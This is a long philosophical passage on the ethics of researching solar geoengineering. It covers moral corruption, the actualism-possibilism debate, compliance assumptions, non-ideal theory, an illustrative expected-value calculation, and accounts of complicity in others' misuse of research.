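History also gives some reason to doubt that people find the case for research so attractive. Gardiner wrote in 2010 that for most of the previous thirty years there was wide agreement that geoengineering would be a bad idea. The temptation to pass the costs of climate change to later generations was there throughout that period. Hamilton predicts that governments and fossil fuel companies are unlikely to use the emergency argument, because stressing how dangerous warming has become would draw attention to their own failure to prevent it. He expects them to say instead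 that geoengineering is the best option economically. If he is right, the emergency argument, which Gardiner distrusts most, is not the one that best suits these governments and companies.

Even if people do find the case for research attractive for the wrong reasons, its popularity would count against it only if they were more likely to accept bad arguments than good ones. Suppose someone starts out thinking the case is as likely to be sound as not. If people would accept a sound case 80% of the time and an unsound one 20% of the time, learning that they have accepted it should raise this person's confidence from 50% to 80%. If wishful thinking raises the second figure to 60%, confidence should rise only to about 57%. If people would accept either kind equally often, their agreement is no evidence either way, and confidence should stay at 50%.

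### Suspicion, burden of proof or refusal

Gardiner has a second reason for asking for "special scrutiny". The nine-step argument appeals to a future emergency, and people often plead an emergency to free themselves from the ordinary constraints of morality. Despots also favor such arguments. His request is easy to accept, because a sound argument would pass the scrutiny, which takes some time and effort but need not stop any research.

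A higher burden of proof is more demanding, because it means rejecting some arguments that would otherwise be good enough. Gardiner thinks supporters of geoengineering bear such a burden, mainly because of the technology's dangers, the political conflict it could cause and what it would mean for humanity's relationship with nature. The burden would therefore remain even if every supporter were selfless. Preston (2011), in *Re-Thinking the Unthinkable*, describes a similar presumption within environmental ethics, strong enough to make geoengineering almost unthinkable in that tradition, and considers two reasons for suspending it.

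Moral corruption probably should not raise the burden of proof further. How much proof to demand normally depends on how harmful a mistake in each direction would be. If a society wrongly refuses to do research, much of the harm may fall on later generations, whom Gardiner wants to protect. The self-interest of people alive today gives them a reason to scrutinize their estimates, but it does not make that mistake any less harmful.

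An argument for refusing all research would need a further premise, that people cannot correct for the temptation by thinking more carefully. Di Paola comes close to this when he asks how people could rely on corrupted judgement to resist corruption. He suggests that individuals might resolve to act against climate change and then decline to reconsider. A flat refusal to study geoengineering could work like a gambler's decision never to enter a casino. Gardiner finds this kind of resolve too rigid, because virtue should respond to reasons and to new information. He also says that geoengineering could be justified in some circumstances that might actually arise.

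A better remedy for unreliable judgement is to consult people who do not share the temptation. *Skewed vulnerabilities and moral corruption in global perspectives on climate engineering* (Carr and Preston, 2017) draws on interviews with members of vulnerable populations, whom researchers have seldom consulted. The interviewees raised some concerns similar to those of the ethicists, and also described ways in which geoengineering could compound existing injustices. Affluent philosophers are therefore not alone in having such worries, although worrying about geoengineering does not amount to opposing research into it.

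### Four replies

Supporters of research can correctly reply that an argument is not false just because it suits the person making it, and Gardiner does not deny this. How much the person's motive matters depends on how easily others can check the claims. A company that sells aircraft has a motive to say that they could reach the stratosphere, but engineers can test whether they do. Nobody can test that way whether a research programme would have negligible political side effects, or how likely an emergency is in 2060. Much of the case for research depends on estimates of this kind, which rest on personal judgement and so leave more room for wishful thinking.

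Opponents of research can have convenient motives too. Wagner says that people on both left and right tend to charge policies with moral hazard only when they already dislike them. American conservatives, he says, raise it against universal health care but not when the government bails out constituents they favour. Some environmentalists want deep social change and resent any technical fix that might make it seem less urgent. Opposing research also takes little sacrifice, since a wealthy person can denounce it and feel virtuous without flying any less. Gardiner concedes something close to this when he writes that refusing to engage, for fear of seeming corrupt, does not make a scientist safe from corruption. But most critics also call for rapid emissions cuts, which would require large sacrifices from affluent people, so their position is not wholly convenient. Their case for those cuts therefore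 deserves less suspicion of self-interest than their case against research.

The most damaging reply seems to be that the charge of corruption could apply to any second-best policy. Wagner recalls that in the mid-1990s many people, including Al Gore, then the US vice president, dismissed talk of adapting to climate change as a distraction from cutting emissions. Adaptation now has an established place in climate policy. Someone could make the same charge even against a carbon price, because it would reduce emissions while leaving other social problems alone. Wagner and Zizzamia (2021), in *Green Moral Hazards*, trace such disputes through American history and conclude that dismissing geoengineering on these grounds is often unproductive.

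Gardiner partly answers this with an idea he calls creative myopia. People show it when they cite strong moral reasons for a course of action, but those reasons support it only because the people citing them have already ruled out better options, for lesser motives that the same reasons condemn. A government that funds geoengineering research to protect future generations, but will not consider a fuel tax because it would lose votes, fits this description, while one that funds the same research and cuts emissions quickly does not. The test counts against policies that offer research as a substitute for emissions cuts, but not against all adaptation, carbon pricing or geoengineering research.

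The people who do the research may have different motives from those who cite it. Hamilton notes that many of the scientists who defend geoengineering research have supported strong emissions cuts for years and are alarmed at the lack of progress. He thinks governments and fossil fuel companies cannot credibly say that they prefer emissions cuts but must prepare for the worst, since they have the power to make the cuts or to stop blocking them. Hamilton also warns researchers against taking money from such sources.

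Preston defended the scientists in *Moral Turbulence and Geoengineering* (2013), a commentary on Gardiner's book. According to Gardiner, Preston argues that leading scientific bodies have said they do not want solar geoengineering used alone, and that people should believe them. Preston also fears that talk of corruption makes well-meaning researchers defensive. Gardiner replies that he cares much more about public debate than about anyone's intentions. So far as individuals matter, he worries about the governments and citizens who hear the arguments, just as he worries more about John Dashwood than about Fanny. Scientists' good intentions might make little difference to what that audience does with their work.

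This reply protects Gardiner's position but also limits it. If the corruption lies mainly in the audience, it gives no reason to distrust a climate modeller's results. It bears on what governments will do with those results, which makes it part of the argument from predicted misuse. Gardiner offers some evidence that official statements do not always reflect what their signatories believe. He quotes Daniel Sarewitz, a member of an American expert panel on geoengineering, who admitted conceding some points to gain political capital for others and said that his colleagues did the same. Gardiner withdrew from that panel's report, largely because it would have left international cooperation to a "coalition of the willing" of well-resourced countries. But the bargaining Sarewitz describes is normal in committees, and it is clearer evidence of compromise than of self-deception.

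### How far the charge supports the third premise

The third premise of the argument from predicted misuse is that the expected harm of the bad response exceeds the good the research would do. Moral corruption could affect both quantities.

The risk of moral corruption is a reason to lower confident estimates of the benefits of research when they rest on the judgement of people who would like them to be true. The adjustment should be modest, and critics should make a similar one to their estimates of the harm.

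Its effect on the probability of a bad response is less obvious. A generation looking for excuses may well use geoengineering research as one, but it will also find others. Governments let emissions rise while geoengineering was still a fringe subject, and they could cite plenty of other reasons for inaction, such as scientific uncertainty and the conduct of other countries. The more corrupt a society's moral reasoning is, the more likely it is to neglect emissions cuts with or without the research, so the research could make little difference.

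The charge is strongest against the geoengineering that governments would actually carry out. Gardiner describes what he calls the paradox of political inertia, in which supporters turn to geoengineering because governments will not accept costly duties to other people, then imagine those governments using it with proper compensation, fair international control and a plan for stopping. These safeguards are demanding much as emissions cuts are, so the same inertia is likely to obstruct them. Preston, for example, describes compensation and long-term political security as requirements for a lasting programme, but a generation intent on passing on its costs could deploy SAI without them. In a later chapter, *Geoengineering: Ethical Questions for Deliberate Climate Manipulators*, Gardiner warns of "parochial geoengineering", meaning interventions that discriminate against future generations.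 An example would be a programme that cooled the climate for today's voters but left later generations with the risk of termination shock.

This is a good reason to expect more harm from deployment, and less benefit from having the technology ready, than supporters usually assume, and it does not require judging their motives. It applies most clearly to research that would make deployment easier, such as developing aircraft and delivery systems, and much less to modelling that might reveal which regions a careless programme would hurt. The charge of moral corruption should therefore raise confidence in the third premise somewhat for the first kind of research and hardly at all for the modelling. The charge is not enough in either case without separate evidence that research would change what governments do.

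## How far to plan on other people acting wrongly

Even if research would lead some governments to behave worse, a climate scientist might reply that scientists should do their own job well and leave governments to do theirs. This reply denies the fourth premise of the argument from predicted misuse, that those who would do or fund the research have reason to take other people's predicted wrongdoing into account. Philosophers have long debated the similar question of whether people who can foresee their own failings should plan around them.

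### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example is Professor Procrastinate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, and many philosophers have used it since, including Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter in 1986. A graduate student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper before presenting it to a possible employer. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but never writes the comments, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write them, but if she agreed, she would freely put them off and never write them.

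Actualists think she should decline, because what an agent ought to do now depends on what would actually happen next, including what the agent would go on to do. If Procrastinate agreed, the student would end up with no job. Possibilists think she should agree, because an agent ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they could perform over the rest of their life, and Procrastinate's best series begins with agreeing. Both sides accept that she can write the comments, but they disagree about whether that should guide her when she won't write them.

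The main objection to possibilism is that people who follow it can bring about the worst outcome. In a grimmer version of the story, the student would commit suicide after failing to get a job, and possibilism still implies that Procrastinate should agree. Possibilists answer that Procrastinate has an unconditional obligation to agree and write the comments, but also a conditional obligation to decline, given that she won't write them.

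Critics of actualism object that it lets people escape their duties by having a bad character. Procrastinate, for example, would not have to help the student, simply because she is the sort of person who wouldn't. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could easily kill nobody on either day. Simple actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. The actualists Jackson and Pargetter soften this result by making obligations relative to the options being compared. If the choice is just between agreeing and declining, Procrastinate ought to decline, but if it is between whole courses of action, she ought to agree and write the comments. She can't both decline and agree, although she would violate no obligation if she agreed and then wrote the comments.

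Several views fall in between. Securitists, such as Douglas Portmore, count only the courses of action that an agent can secure by what they intend now. If firmly resolving today would lead Procrastinate to write the comments, she ought to agree and make that resolution. If no resolution she could make today would last until the deadline, she ought to decline. Michael McKinsey instead ranks obligations, so that a person who fails to take the best course still ought to take the second best, and so on. Travis Timmerman describes a hybrid view with a practical "ought" that takes a person's shortcomings into account. In this practical sense, it may be that she ought to do something wrong now to stop herself from doing something worse later. *Probabilism* presents another compromise for people who think that free choice requires an open future. No view has won general acceptance.

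### Other people's failures and one's own

PhilPapers' *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the pattern these cases share. Doing something well would be best, not doing it would be second best, and doing it badly would be worst, but the agent would in fact do it badly. Critics of solar geoengineering research see a similar pattern there. Research followed by responsible use might be best, but they expect the use to be reckless, which would be worse than no research.

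Procrastinate herself would let the student down, whereas a climate modeller who publishes a paper does not then set emissions policy or send up the aircraft. This difference matters because possibilism tells each agent to play their part in the best series of acts open to that agent, and other people's choices are not part of that series. Most possibilists therefore take other people's acts as given, just as actualists do.

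Suppose Procrastinate asks a friend what to do, and the friend knows that she will never write the comments, whatever anyone tells her. Surely the friend should tell her to decline, and actualists take this as evidence that she ought to decline. Possibilists such as Fred Feldman agree about the advice but deny that it shows she ought to decline. They think that, given how Procrastinate will behave, the best the friend can do is give her advice that is strictly false. Feldman compares her to a contrary child who always does the opposite of what he is told. Nobody should tell such a child to turn right if hundreds of lives depend on his turning right.

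A climate scientist is in the friend's position. The scientist may believe that governments could and should use the research well, but has to decide what to do in light of how they will actually use it. So neither theory supports the reply that predicted misuse is the politicians' business and that scientists may ignore it. The fourth premise is true if it means only that predicted misuse is one reason among others and can be outweighed. It leaves open who would be to blame for the misuse. The scientist can also take governments' conduct as given without assuming that nobody can influence it. The decision depends on how governments would respond to each option, and they might respond differently to a paper published with a prominent warning.

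The original debate between actualists and possibilists applies again when people use "we" to mean a single agent. Gardiner observes that supporters of the Arm the Future argument seem to use the word for something that lasts through time, such as humanity or the United States. If humanity is the agent, then its failure to cut emissions is its own future failure, and "We shall probably not cut emissions, so we had better study geoengineering" resembles "I shall never write the comments, so I had better decline". An actualist can accept both arguments. A possibilist will say that humanity ought to cut its emissions, but will also reject the argument that we should not do the research because we would misuse it, since humanity could do the research and then use it well.

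Securitism seems the most helpful view here, because neither humanity nor a country over a century can form a single intention and carry it out. A government in 2026 can secure things like this year's fuel taxes and the terms of its research funding, but not what its successors will do in 2060. It should therefore treat their conduct much as it treats a foreign country's, as something to forecast and perhaps influence.

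An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports trying to influence one's own future behavior. Apathetic Andy will give money to charity tomorrow only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer, who argues for such giving. Possibilism permits him to play video games instead, because he could play them and still give the money. Actualism requires him to read. Similarly, a government that foresees its own weakness has a reason to restrain itself in advance, for instance by writing emissions targets into law before funding any research.

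### Hope for one policy and cynicism about the other

If forecasts of wrongdoing count, they should at least be accurate and consistent. Clark argues that both sides in the dispute over SAI research often fail this test. She distinguishes full compliance, the assumption that everyone will from now on move away from fossil fuels as fast as morality requires, from partial compliance, the assumption that some will not. She takes the required speed to be roughly the pace that the Paris climate agreement demands.

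Some supporters argue for research even assuming full compliance. In a 2021 newspaper article, the geoengineering researcher David Keith argued that if the world reached net-zero emissions by 2050, temperatures would soon stop rising but would stay high, and the resulting heatwaves, storms and rising seas would hurt poor people most. Other supporters argue that SAI could make a slower transition acceptable, leaving more time to retrain coal workers and rebuild power grids. Clark thinks such arguments are useful for setting a goal and identifying who stands in its way. But they can't establish what to do now, because no one should expect full compliance. When she wrote, the policies in force pointed to 2.7°C of warming by the end of the century. A research programme that would be harmless if governments behaved well might therefore do harm in practice.

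Most arguments for research therefore assume partial compliance. Joshua Horton and Keith gave the best-known version in 2016. Their argument resembles the Arm the Future argument, but they emphasize how severely slow emissions cuts would harm the world's poor and how much of that harm well-researched SAI could relieve in the short term.

The philosopher Marion Hourdequin challenged this in 2018. If countries like the United States really cared about the global poor, she wrote, they could pay for more adaptation in poor countries or take on a larger share of emissions cuts. Horton and Keith seem to expect neither. But if rich countries care too little about the poor to do either, it is hard to see why they would put the poor first when they develop geoengineering.

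Horton and Keith have an answer, because they never claimed that rich countries would put the poor first. They suggested that a country using SAI for its own ends might also help the rest of the world, as a "virtual byproduct" of its self-interest. For example, a government that cooled the planet to protect its own farms would also cool farms elsewhere. Clark accepts that this is consistent with the rest of their argument, since they assume throughout that rich countries help poor ones only when they also help themselves. Whether SAI would in fact help poor countries depends on its physical effects. Clark cites a 2022 study which found that SAI could raise the risk of malaria in some developing countries, though she suspects that SAI could easily be better for the poor than unchecked warming.

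She thinks a related objection is stronger. If rich countries act only in their own interest, they have little reason to keep paying for emissions cuts once SAI has removed the most visible damage. Horton and Keith justify the research by predicting that these countries will cut emissions too slowly, yet they seem to assume that having the technology would not slow the cuts further. Selfish deployment might cool a poor country's farms, but the cooling might replace emissions cuts rather than add to them.

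Critics of research make the opposite mistake. In 2022, more than sixty academics published a case for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They wrote that the "current world order seems unfit" to reach fair and effective agreements on controlling it, yet they described decarbonisation as feasible if governments took the right steps. Clark asks why governments that can't agree on how to manage SAI should be able to transform the world's energy system in a few decades. If they can do that, perhaps they can also be trusted not to treat SAI as an excuse to delay decarbonisation.

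A critic could reply that SAI itself would make governments behave worse, because governments that would cut emissions without it might do less if they had it. Clark accepts that this is possible, but calls it a special pessimism about the technology and says it needs evidence. Fewer visible disasters could make emissions cuts a lower political priority, but lower damage costs could also free up money for them. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question.

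The charge of inconsistency seems fair against people who assume different motives for the same governments at different stages of an argument. It is weaker against people who expect the same motives to produce different results. A selfish government might build solar farms because they have become cheap, yet refuse to let foreigners help set the planet's temperature. Countries can also decarbonise one by one, whereas a single SAI programme would affect the whole world. The 2022 article could therefore be right on both points, but it would need to show that self-interest alone could drive the energy transition fast enough. That is much harder to believe than that self-interest will drive part of the transition.

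### What to assume about the powerful

The right plan depends on what kind of wrongdoing to expect as well as how much, which Clark illustrates with an example. Ten people need to build a dam before a flood, and five of them have shown that they will not help. If those five just sit around drinking coffee, the others should work harder and finish the dam. But if the five steal materials at night and knock down what the others have built, it may be better to give up on the dam and have each household prepare for the flood, even though that would be a heavy burden.

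A common assumption, which the philosopher Mark Budolfson calls the Realist Feasibility Constraint, is that nations act only in the interests of their current citizens. Clark doubts this, because leaders may be corrupt or face perverse incentives, and a country may have no single interest to pursue. She proposes assuming instead that powerful political actors will keep advancing what they believe, perhaps wrongly, to be their own interests. This assumption, which she calls "Noncompliance of the Powerful", focuses on the politicians, companies and lobby groups with the most influence over policy. In support, she cites work by Martin Gilens and others on American politics, which found that policies popular with ordinary citizens usually fail if the economic elite does not support them.

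Clark sketches two futures on this assumption. In the first, scientists collectively give up SAI research. Fossil fuel interests still slow the transition and promote false solutions such as natural gas. Warming passes 1.5°C, probably by a wide margin, and brings mass migration, conflict and worse heatwaves. Adaptation favours the rich, and nobody can relieve the damage quickly. In the second, SAI research receives extensive funding, and powerful people use the research to stall the transition, so emissions fall even more slowly than in the first. If anyone deploys SAI, they set the temperature to maximise the economic output of the richest nations. Ocean acidification and other effects of carbon dioxide continue, and the risks of termination shock and international conflict grow.

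Most of the dispute has been about whether research would encourage wrongdoing, as if that would settle the matter. Clark thinks people should instead assume that research will slow emissions cuts and then ask whether to do it anyway. They would then be comparing insufficient mitigation without the research to a future with even less mitigation but a chance that later decision-makers could relieve some of the consequences. She gives no verdict, and she does not think that consequences alone should decide it.

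This framing of the choice is helpful, and it shows that a critic who proves mitigation deterrence has not yet proved the third premise, that the harm exceeds the benefit. But the two futures are rough sketches. Clark admits that they leave out schemes for governing SAI, which might change powerful people's incentives. They are also a poor guide to modelling alone, because she uses "research" to mean work extensive enough to make deployment possible within a reasonable time.

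### Failures within one's own control

Not everyone is entitled to argue from the prediction that powerful people will act wrongly. Clark imagines a fossil fuel executive who argues that the world needs SAI research because fossil fuel executives will go on acting wrongly. The executive's prediction may be correct, but her own choices help make it so, and she could change how her company behaves. She therefore can't justify the research by treating those choices as fixed. Clark warns her readers, who tend to be well educated and relatively powerful, against making the same mistake.

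Clark links this to a test from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that a policy is not fully justified if the argument for it fails when certain people present it. Cohen's best-known example is a kidnapper who argues that the parents ought to pay him because children should be with their parents and he will not return their child unless they pay. The parents could accept this argument from a police negotiator, but it is outrageous coming from the kidnapper, because he is the one choosing to keep the child unless they pay.

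This bears on governments more than on scientists. A minister who says that her country must fund SAI research because other countries will not cut their emissions may have a good argument. If she says it must do so because her own government will not cut emissions, she should explain why not. The same goes for a minister who refuses to fund research because her own government would then relax its climate policy, since it could fund the research and keep the policy unchanged. Critics who warn a government about predicted misuse should therefore distinguish its own misuse from misuse by others.

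People sometimes have good reason to plan around their own weakness. Someone who tends to drive home drunk should leave the car keys at home when going to a party. In McKinsey's terms, leaving the keys behind fulfils a secondary obligation, but the primary obligation to stay sober or take a taxi remains just as binding.

Gardiner worries about "moral schizophrenia", a phrase he takes from the philosopher Michael Stocker, who used it for a split between people's motives and their moral reasons, not for the illness. Gardiner supposes that many policies would be better than a modest research programme, and that only our own inertia rules them out. He then wonders how much force remains in the claim that we are morally required to do the research, when we are conspicuously refusing to do everything else we were morally required to do first. A person who ignores every serious duty and then speaks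 earnestly of a duty to prepare the lesser evil seems to take morality seriously only when doing so is easy.

Gardiner's later paper *Geoengineering and Moral Schizophrenia* separates two questions that he thinks people neglect when they appeal to an emergency. The first is under what future conditions geoengineering might become justified, including what protections and compensation people would receive. The second is what has led people to push for geoengineering and what that implies. In his chapter *Geoengineering*, he puts the second question in a form he calls paradoxical, asking what we should do, ethically speaking, given that we have not done what we should.

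McKinsey's ranking of obligations removes some of the paradox. A government that will not cut its emissions enough may still have a secondary obligation to do research, and doing the research would not cancel its primary obligation to cut emissions. Gardiner's worry is therefore not a reason to forgo the research.

### Non-ideal theory

Political philosophers discuss the same difficulty in non-ideal theory, which asks what to do in an unjust society. Ideal theory, a term from John Rawls, asks what a perfectly just society would do. A perfectly just world would have cut its emissions long ago and would probably never need SAI. Morrow and Svoboda (2016), in *Geoengineering and Non-Ideal Theory*, argue that this doesn't settle the question, because some acts only make sense once somebody has done wrong or might do so. For example, it can be right to punish a criminal or defend a victim, though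 neither would be possible in a world without wrongdoing.

They use a branch of non-ideal theory called clinical theory, which starts from a clear injustice and looks for a politically feasible way to reduce it. A policy must also pass two moral tests. The harms and injustices it causes must be in proportion to the good it does, and no other feasible policy may be more just. SAI might pass the test of proportion if it gave several billion people time to adapt while causing periodic droughts in some regions. It would fail if it drastically reduced rainfall in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, just to make adaptation somewhat cheaper in North America and Western Europe.

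Governments could excuse themselves too easily by calling a policy infeasible, since almost anything is infeasible for a government that refuses to do it. Morrow and Svoboda therefore tie feasibility to effort. A better policy counts as feasible if its advocates would have a reasonable chance of success after investing as much effort as they morally should, and if they have the resources to do so. The more justice the policy would achieve, the more effort they owe it. Political resistance does not leave anyone free to choose an unjust alternative, especially when the obstacle is the wrongdoers' own weakness of will or moral corruption. This applies to whole governments as it does to the fossil fuel executive. The case is different when a third party refuses to cooperate with people who are otherwise willing.

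Morrow and Svoboda argue that clinical theory gives only weak support to deploying stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). One difficulty is how to end a programme. If emissions cuts succeeded, the main reason for imposing SAI's risks would disappear, and if they failed, the risks would grow with the dose. Yet the gradual phase-out needed to avoid termination shock might never become politically possible if the cooling had weakened the will to cut emissions. Morrow and Svoboda still conclude that research should continue within the limits of research ethics. People can therefore give great weight to predicted wrongdoing, and expect governments to deploy SAI badly, without opposing research.

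### A worked example

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the assumption about compliance. Suppose that the outcome without research is −60, where zero would be a world without climate damage. With research that governments use well, the outcome is −20, and with research that they misuse, it is −90. If p is the chance of misuse, the expected outcome of research is

−20 × (1 − p) − 90 × p = −20 − 70p.

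Without the research, the outcome is valued at −60. Good use would improve it by 40 and misuse would worsen it by 30, so the research is worth doing only if p, the probability of misuse, is below 4/7, or about 57%.

| Assumption about those who control the technology | Chance of misuse | Expected outcome of research | Compared with −60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them comply | 0% | −20 | 40 better |
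| They are as likely to misuse it as not | 50% | −55 | 5 better |
| They will probably misuse it | 80% | −76 | 16 worse |
| They will certainly misuse it | 100% | −90 | 30 worse |

The two sides could agree on every outcome and still reach opposite conclusions, because they differ on how they expect people to act. Assuming full compliance sets the chance of misuse at zero. Noncompliance of the Powerful raises that chance, but how much depends on whether selfish use of the knowledge would also be harmful. Horton and Keith doubt that it would.

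The figure of −60 also depends on a forecast that governments will cut emissions too slowly. Suppose that governments good enough to use research well would also cut emissions faster without it, making the outcome without research −30 under good governments and −60 under bad ones. Research then gains only 10 if governments are good and still loses 30 if they are bad, so it is worth doing only if the chance of bad government is below 25%. Supporters who are pessimistic about emissions but optimistic about SAI would compare −27, from a 10% chance of misuse, with −60 and find research better by 33, when a consistent forecast makes it better by only 6. Critics with the opposite bias might compare −83, from a 90% chance of misuse, with the −30 of a world that cuts emissions quickly. They would find research worse by 53, about twice the 26 that a consistent forecast gives.

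The value assigned to misuse matters just as much as its likelihood. If selfish deployment led to −50 instead of −90, research would be better than no research (−60) even if misuse were certain. A critic therefore has to show both that misuse is likely and that it would be worse than no research.

Finally, different people may have to use different values of p. Using the original figures, suppose the chance of misuse is 70%, but would fall to 40% if one powerful government resolved to behave well and kept to it. A scientist who can't influence that government faces an expected outcome of −69 and does better to leave the research alone. The government can reduce the chance to 40%, which gives an expected outcome of −48, so it ought to fund the research and behave well. It can't use the 70% chance of misuse as a reason to refuse, because nearly half of that chance depends on its own conduct.

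## Responsibility for what others do with research

Suppose a climate modeller publishes a study of how to cool Europe cheaply by releasing particles over the northern hemisphere alone. Ten years later a government uses the method, and the rains fail in the Sahel. Actualists and most possibilists would agree that the modeller had a reason to consider such misuse before publishing. Whether she shares the blame for the drought is a further question. Many defenders of research would say she does not, because the government made its own choice.

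### Free choices that break the chain

The best-known legal version of this defence comes from a 1959 book by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains it in three steps. First, a cause of some harm must be something without which the harm would not have happened. Second, of the things that meet this condition, only free, informed human acts and abnormal coincidences count as causes, and the rest are background. Third, such an act causes the harm only if no other such act or coincidence comes between it and the harm. On this view, the government caused the drought, and the modeller's study was part of the background, like the invention of aircraft.

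In English-speaking legal systems, a later person's act breaks the chain of causation only if that person is sane and uncoerced, acts on motives the first person did not supply, and is seriously culpable. Serious culpability usually means intending the harm, or sometimes recklessly risking it, but negligence is not enough. This rule gives an odd result for geoengineering. A government that knowingly ruined its neighbours' harvests would relieve the modeller of responsibility, but one that ruined them through a good-faith mistake would not.

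It is also unclear why adding a later cause should remove an earlier one. A separate entry, also called *Causation in the Law*, on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website gives the example of a stabbed man who drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. The stabbing still helped cause his death. Courts may really be deciding which risks the attacker should bear, and they usually exclude extraordinary events. But if a government department takes young offenders to the seaside and they vandalise some yachts, a court may well hold the department responsible, because the vandalism was predictable even though it was freely chosen. Critics of solar geoengineering research think that misuse would be predictable too.

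In a 1985 paper, *Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility*, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman criticised the idea that a person's moral responsibility for a harm ends when someone else's action intervenes. Blomberg (2023) cites him in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* to support two points. The first is that responsibility depends on whether a person could foresee that their act would lead to the harm, whether or not it did so through someone else's decision. The second is that assigning one person a large share of the blame does not leave less for another.

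Blomberg's main example fits research unusually well because it involves only passing on true information. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance Omar will kill Mouzone in revenge. Omar freely does so. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame as if he had shot at Mouzone himself with the same chance of killing him, even though no legal system Blomberg knows of would hold him liable. Most people would blame Stringer for the killing if he had lied to Omar, and he could have foreseen the result equally well in both cases.

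This seems right about Stringer, but he intends the murder. Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrongdoing can also be responsible for it, though not fully blameworthy. Most researchers are not even reckless if the expected benefits of their work justify the risk, and hardly any could predict with 80% confidence what a particular government will do decades later. Zimmerman and Blomberg show that the government's freedom does not by itself excuse the modeller, though what she knew and intended might.

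### Enabling, encouraging and foreseeing

A person can be involved in someone else's wrong in several ways. One man might procure a killing by paying the killer, a second might enable it by selling him the gun, and a third might encourage it by reminding him how much he hates the victim. Hart and Honoré were reluctant to say that the second and third straightforwardly cause the death, particularly if the killer could have found another gun and already hated the victim enough to kill him.

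A company that sells high-altitude aircraft to a reckless government enables a bad deployment of stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI). A scientist who assures ministers that SAI makes emissions cuts less urgent encourages them to delay. Foreseeing misuse, however, is a state of mind and does not contribute to it. An oceanographer who correctly expects politicians to abuse another team's paper has no part in the abuse. Foresight affects a person's blame only when that person also does something that contributes to the misuse.

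The entry on Gardner's website suggests that people bear more of the risk when they give others a reason to do something than when they only give them an opportunity. If so, what scientists say about their results may matter more than the results. Scientists who publish a model run showing how to cool the planet give a government an opportunity, but if their press release calls stratospheric aerosol injection (SAI) a substitute for closing coal plants, they also give it something to cite as a reason.

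According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts also hold that an act did not cause a harm if it did not make the harm more likely, even if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose that publishing a map of regional rainfall effects lowers the chance of a disastrous deployment from 20% to 10%, because most governments heed the warning. One government ignores the warning and uses the map to plan a selfish programme, which causes a drought. The drought might never have happened without the map, but it would be harsh to blame the scientists who drew it, because publishing it made disaster less likely.

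### Two accounts of complicity

In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz ties complicity to "participatory intention", the intention to do one's part in something that a group does together. In his view, people who act on such an intention are accountable for what the group does, even if their own part made no difference. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and hardly any of them individually affected the outcome. Peter Levine explains in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* that this accountability is in addition to the responsibility people have for harm they cause directly.

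Kutz's account would cover a junior engineer who joined a government's deployment programme, but not a university modeller whose paper a foreign ministry downloads, because the modeller never meant to take part in the ministry's plan.

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, object that Kutz blurs the difference between joining in a wrong and contributing to one. They call people who plan and carry out a wrong together co-principals, each of whom bears full responsibility for it. Complicity is a secondary contribution to someone else's wrong. How much blame it deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how far the contributor is responsible for their own act, how much the act contributes, and how far the contributor shares the wrongdoer's purpose. According to *What is complicity?*, a summary of the theory, someone is not complicit if they don't know that they are contributing,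 or don't know that what they are contributing to is wrong.

Morrow (2014), in *Ethical aspects of the mitigation obstruction argument against climate engineering research*, points out that if geoengineering promised to be effective enough, it might justify some reduction in efforts to cut emissions. The danger is a reduction so large or badly planned that climate policy as a whole becomes worse than it would have been without the research. A scientist whose work leads a government to cut emissions slightly more slowly may therefore not have contributed to any wrong.

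Lepora and Goodin measure a contribution to a wrong by its centrality, the proportion of the ways the wrong might happen, weighted by their probability, in which the contribution would be necessary. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a reckless government would use purpose-built aircraft, a 30% chance that it would use converted military tankers and a 10% chance that it would use balloons. A firm's design for the purpose-built aircraft then has a centrality of 0.6. If another firm would supply an equally good design in two-thirds of the cases in which the government wanted one, the first design's centrality falls to 0.2.

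By these tests, the modeller bears little responsibility for what others do with her study. Other groups run similar models, so her study is rarely necessary for anything a government does. She can guess that some politician will misquote her, but not who will deploy what, or when. She also doesn't want to help anyone delay emissions cuts or shift rainfall away from a rival. Lepora and Goodin also consider reversibility, which counts against her because nobody can withdraw a published result from circulation.

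An engineer designing delivery aircraft is more open to blame than the modeller, because the design has few uses apart from deployment and the engineer can usually find out who the customer is. How much more depends largely on how closely the engineer and customer work together. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* gives the example of consultants who customise and install a biometric database so that an oppressive regime can track innocent people, and classes them as co-principals. An engineer who adapted aircraft for a government's plan to cool only its own hemisphere would be in much the same position. An engineer who published a general design study with no customer in mind would be closer to the modeller.

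A funder's responsibility depends most on the terms of the grant. Its money may be essential to a whole programme, though not to any one result. It can also foresee more than the people it pays, since it sees all the projects together and chooses how close to deployment they get. The smaller of Britain's two public programmes pays only for modelling and laboratory work, which limits what it could contribute to a bad deployment. An investor who will profit only if somebody deploys shares a purpose with any government that wants to deploy too early, even if the investor would prefer that the government wait.

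In *The ethical problem with research into geoengineering*, the philosopher Benjamin Hale rejects such distinctions, arguing that if geoengineering is impermissible, so is research that aims at it, including modelling. Research on nuclear fission or genetic modification can serve other purposes, he says, but geoengineering research generally cannot. His argument is somewhat convincing about the aircraft engineer, but much less so about a modeller who wants to find out whether SAI would be disastrous, because her research is about geoengineering but does not aim at it.

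### George and the keener rival

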